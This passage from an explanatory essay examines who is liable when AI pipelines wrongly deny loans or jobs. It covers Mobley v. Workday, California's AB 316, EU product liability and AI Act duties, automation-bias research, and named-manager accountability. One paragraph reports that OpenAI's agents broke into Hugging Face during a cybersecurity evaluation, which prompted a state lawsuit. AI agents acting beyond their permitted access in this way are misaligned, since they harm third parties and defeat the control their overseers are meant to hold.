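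By November 2026 more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two November 10 filings in which Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse the wider class actions the plaintiffs want. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge separately for each job whether Workday was an agent. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

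An employer could argue the opposite, that the software had buried an application before any recruiter saw it. If courts accepted the vendor's argument in one case and the employer's in the next, a rejected applicant would have nobody to sue. Lin's ruling reduces that risk because making the vendor liable doesn't release the employer.

### Rules against blaming the software

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, which would include both the vendor and the bank if the loan applicant sued in California.

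The statute is less than a page long and leaves most defences available. Defendants can still offer evidence that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another person or company was at fault. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed an earlier version because they feared courts would exclude evidence on these points, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). The California Legislature's *AB 316* describes amendments made in September 2025 that clarified what defendants could still present.

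So the bank can't defend itself in a California court by saying that the agent decided by itself to treat the pay stub as monthly. It can still argue that the vendor's unfair score misrouted the file, and the vendor can argue that the approver should have opened the pay stub. The law mainly keeps the dispute among parties that a court can order to pay. In a layered pipeline, these arguments between companies are likely to matter more than attempts to blame the software. The committee knew of no defendant who had won by blaming an autonomous AI, and its only example of an attempt was *Moffatt*.

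Foreseeability may be the harder issue. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) that machine-learning systems can behave in ways that neither developers nor deployers can foresee, which makes it hard for courts to apply ordinary liability rules. A defendant who is barred from blaming the AI can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did, and can use much of the same evidence to do so.

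California's lawsuit against OpenAI may test this. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The state sued in November and, according to the Los Angeles Times, alleged that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. If AB 316 applies, OpenAI can't defend itself by saying that the agents acted autonomously, but it can still argue that the attack wasn't foreseeable.

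A similar rule in Connecticut, SB 5, has barred employers since October 1, 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. Together with *Mobley*, a rule like this would make it harder for employers to blame the software or for vendors to argue that they are only suppliers.

### European rules and their dates

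European Union countries have until December 9, 2026 to put a revised Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive covers products sold after that date and treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. If a system and a component inside it are both defective, the injured person can recover full compensation from either maker. No contract term can take that right away, so the vendor's licence, which disclaims responsibility for individual loans, would not protect it from an injured person's claim.

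But the directive wouldn't help the loan applicant. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not financial loss or discrimination alone. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped more. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

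The AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI systems and classes assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The provider, here the vendor, must design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, and override or stop it. The deployer, here the bank, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. People affected by certain decisions can also ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations", as MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Explainability* notes.

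A bank takes on the duties of a provider if it puts its own name on the vendor's system, substantially modifies it, or changes its purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A provider must also have a written agreement with the companies that supply its components, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This requirement addresses Widder and Nafus's finding that developers often knew little about what happened outside their own module.

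Most of these duties don't apply yet, because a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them from August 2026. Medsker and Virmani see the delay, together with the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive, as a retreat just as companies began using agents for serious work.

| European rule | Position in early December 2026 | Use to an applicant wrongly denied a loan |
|---|---|---|
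| Product Liability Directive | Due in national law by December 9, 2026 | None, if the loss is only financial |
| AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn | None |
| AI Act duties on high-risk systems | December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring; August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products | Better checks and records, but no compensation |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | In force since 2018 | Explanation, human review and sometimes compensation |

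The ruling closest to the loan pipeline came under the oldest of these laws. A German bank refused a customer a loan after receiving a score from the credit agency SCHUFA. The customer asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, called the rest a trade secret, and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

The GDPR restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges pointed out that otherwise there would be a gap in the customer's protection, because the credit agency could say it hadn't decided anything and the bank usually wouldn't know how the agency had reached the score. Judge Lin worried about the same kind of gap in *Mobley*. Both courts considered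 how much the software's output influenced the result, not only who had formally made the decision.

### Having a duty and holding the evidence

A bank can be legally required to explain a loan denial and still be unable to do so. Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log the inputs and outputs of an outside AI service, but not the model version, the instructions, the thresholds or the documents the system retrieved. The supplier may then replace the model, so a bank that investigates a complaint months later may be testing a different system from the one that denied the loan.

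For the invented loan, the evidence would be spread across the pipeline.

| What the applicant wants to know | Record that would answer it | Probable holder |
|---|---|---|
| Why does the bank think I earn $24,000? | The pay stub, and a log of how the agent read it | Technology team |
| Why was my credit score low? | The model version, its inputs and its training data | Vendor |
| Did anybody check? | The times at which the approver opened and signed the file | Bank, if it records them |
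| Has this happened to others? | A comparison of pay stubs and recorded incomes across many files | Nobody, until someone makes it |

US law entitles a rejected borrower to the specific reasons for a denial. A bank that used the wrong income figure could answer that the applicant's debts were too high for their income. That would be the true reason, and an attentive applicant might realise that the figure was wrong, but many would not, since the letter needn't show the calculation. A duty to give reasons works much better if the bank also has to send the figures it used.

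*Mobley* shows how hard it can be for the injured party to supply the evidence. Workday says that for most of the people who joined the age claim, "there is no evidence" that its AI features ever scored them. It also says that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This may be a good defence, but applicants can't see which features an employer uses, so they depend on records held by the companies they are suing or complaining about.

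Courts can instead count missing evidence against the party that should have it. Air Canada disputed Moffatt's claim without showing what the bereavement fare would have been. Rivers inferred that the airline's evidence wouldn't have helped it, and accepted Moffatt's figure of about C$380 each way. The Product Liability Directive has a stronger version of this rule. Once a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective.

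If courts presume that missing logs would have counted against a bank, the bank has less reason to seek deniability by not keeping them. This presumption would also penalise banks that were merely disorganised, which seems fair when records are cheap to keep. It could be harsh on a small firm whose supplier refuses to share information, unless the firm could recover the cost from the supplier.

### When accountability makes people check

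Many organisations meet these duties by naming a person to check the AI's work. Vincze (2026), in *Who's in control of your business?*, uses the term "accountability theater" for a reviewer who lacks the time, training or authority to challenge the AI. The AI Act requires training and authority but doesn't mention time, although a regulator might treat it as part of the support reviewers need. Unless it does, a bank could appoint a well-trained approver with full power to overrule the agent and still send that person 2,000 files a day.

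Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking. It leads people to follow bad advice despite evidence against it (an error of commission), as when the approver signs the denial with the pay stub available. It also leads them to miss problems because the system didn't flag them (an error of omission).

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested whether having to answer for one's work reduces these errors. Students carried out a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Those who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Being accountable for other parts of the task did not reduce errors. An approver who has to answer only for the number of files processed per hour may check them less.

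The result may not carry over to experienced staff. In an earlier experiment with airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that telling pilots they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. Feeling responsible may improve checking, or careful pilots may be more inclined to feel responsible. The same research group found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss problems and to follow bad advice, so a second approver might not have caught the wrong income.

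*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the wider research and found that accountability improves judgement only under fairly specific conditions. People think most carefully when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to someone whose views they don't know. That person should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how the decision was made.

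People who know what their audience wants tend to shift towards it. If they learn only after committing themselves that they are accountable, they tend to defend what they did. Accountability can also make some biases worse, because people who try harder may give weight to irrelevant details.

The invented bank meets almost none of these conditions. Approvers know that the manager wants speed. They hear about a particular file only after an applicant complains, when they have reason to defend their decision. Leib and colleagues' results suggest that approvers may also be blamed more for a bad loan if they overruled the agent to make it.

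A better arrangement would be for the bank to tell approvers each morning that an auditor will pick some of that day's files, approved or denied, and ask how they checked the income. The auditor would need to have no connection to the hourly target. Nobody has tested this in a loan office with AI agents, and it might achieve little if the approvers still had only three minutes per file.

### Oversight as a licence for bad systems

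Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examines 41 policies that require or recommend such oversight. Most assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes. Green reviews research showing that people generally can't do this reliably, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice, or do both in biased ways. Explanations of an algorithm's output often don't help.

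An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. That official takes the blame when something goes wrong, which leaves the vendor and the senior managers who chose the algorithm less exposed. UnitedHealth and Cigna both defended their systems partly by saying what the software didn't decide, and a doctor's signature gave Cigna's batch denials the form of a medical judgement.

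Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review and approve this justification. If an agency could not show that its reviewers caught errors, it could not rely on them to justify the system.

Green wrote about governments, and a bank has no public to vote on its software, but a regulator could still apply the first part of his proposal by asking for a trial. The bank could mix 100 files with known mistakes in with its ordinary ones and report how many the approvers caught. If they caught 10, the human check would be a poor reason to permit the system. If they caught 90, the objection would be much weaker for that system, though the bank would have to repeat the test as the work became routine.

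Human review of AI decisions can still be worthwhile. An approver who catches 10% of wrong denials helps those applicants, as long as the bank doesn't treat the review as proof that the other denials are correct. Green's objection is strongest when the promise of oversight persuades an institution to adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected.

### Owning a decision, a batch or the whole system

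The advice accompanying the September 2026 panel from MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG was to name a human for every decision and also govern the whole system. This advice reflects informed opinion rather than evidence of what works. Its two parts can conflict because naming a person for each decision encourages managers to look for that person's mistake, when the cause may be a target, a contract or a missing test.

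MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* favours spreading ownership across teams. It proposes "narrative responsibility", in which an organisation reconstructs the full story behind a failure instead of looking for one culprit. The article of the same title in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East cites Boeing, which dismissed its chief executive after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. In 2024 a panel blew off another 737 MAX in flight, and the next chief executive also left.

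Boeing's history is a good reason not to expect one dismissal to fix a company, but it is weaker support for shared ownership, which can leave everyone waiting for someone else to act. In the experiments on teams of AI agents, making every coder responsible for the whole system did not reliably help, while appointing a safety lead who could change any file usually did. People may behave differently, but a bank would be unwise to assume that shared ownership is enough.

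Much depends on what the named person owns.

| What the person owns | What they can do | What they are likely to miss | Powers they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision | Correct this applicant's income | A fault repeated across thousands of files | Time to read the file, and freedom to reject the draft |
| A batch of decisions | Estimate the error rate and hold back the letters | A rare error that hurts one person | Access to original documents, and power to stop the batch |
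| The system | Change the target, the agent's instructions or the vendor | What a particular applicant's file contains | Complaint data, test results and control of the budget |

Making one person responsible for an individual decision suits applicants, because that person has to reopen their file. It works when there are few files and each needs judgement. MIT Sloan's *A framework for determining when AI can make decisions* proposes dividing decisions between people and AI according to how ambiguous and risky they are. A bank could likewise reserve individual responsibility for borderline cases, as long as the agent's mistakes didn't determine which cases looked borderline. The invented applicant's file, for example, would have seemed clear because it showed a debt ratio of 65%.

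A batch owner can oversee more decisions by checking a random sample. If the bank produces 2,000 draft denials and the owner checks 300 at random and finds no errors, the bank can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the batch are wrong. At ten minutes a file, this takes 50 hours, compared with 333 hours to check everything. But an error rate just under 1% could still mean nearly 20 wrong denials, and those applicants would need an easy way to complain to someone who could correct their figures.

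Only a system owner can deal with causes such as the hourly target. British banking regulators have tried making individual managers responsible for specific areas. After the financial crisis, a parliamentary commission reported in 2013 that top bankers had escaped accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Since 2016, every senior manager at a British bank has needed a written statement of what they are responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager if they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

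Regulators applied this at the bank TSB, which in April 2018 moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform that a company in its parent group had built and was to run. The move failed, and many customers couldn't use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 after finding that he had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready to operate the platform.

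The reasoning in the TSB case would fit the invented bank well, although TSB's failure didn't involve AI. Abarca's job included checking what the supplier told the bank, even though he hadn't built the platform, and regulators didn't have to show that he intended harm. Similarly, a manager named as owner of the lending pipeline couldn't just rely on the vendor's average error rate or the approvers' signatures.

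This approach has limits. Regulators have brought few such cases, and they must prove that the manager acted unreasonably, because the government dropped a plan to make managers prove they had acted reasonably. A company could also name a relatively junior person as system owner without giving them control of the budget. Many companies are at an earlier stage. *Insights Week 12 · 2026* (2026), from the consultancy Praesum, reports that the firm spoke to Dutch organisations in early 2026 and that none of those already using AI agents had a formal policy on which decisions the agents could make alone.

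The three kinds of ownership can work together if the bank gives each a different task. The approver could correct individual files, a batch owner could sample the day's denials before the letters go out, and the manager could own the pipeline and the target. If the batch owner found several misread pay stubs, the manager would have to pause the agent and have the technology team check earlier files for the same mistake. The bank could still blame the approver for missing one pay stub, but the manager would have a written duty to explain why the pipeline gave the approver three minutes to find it.
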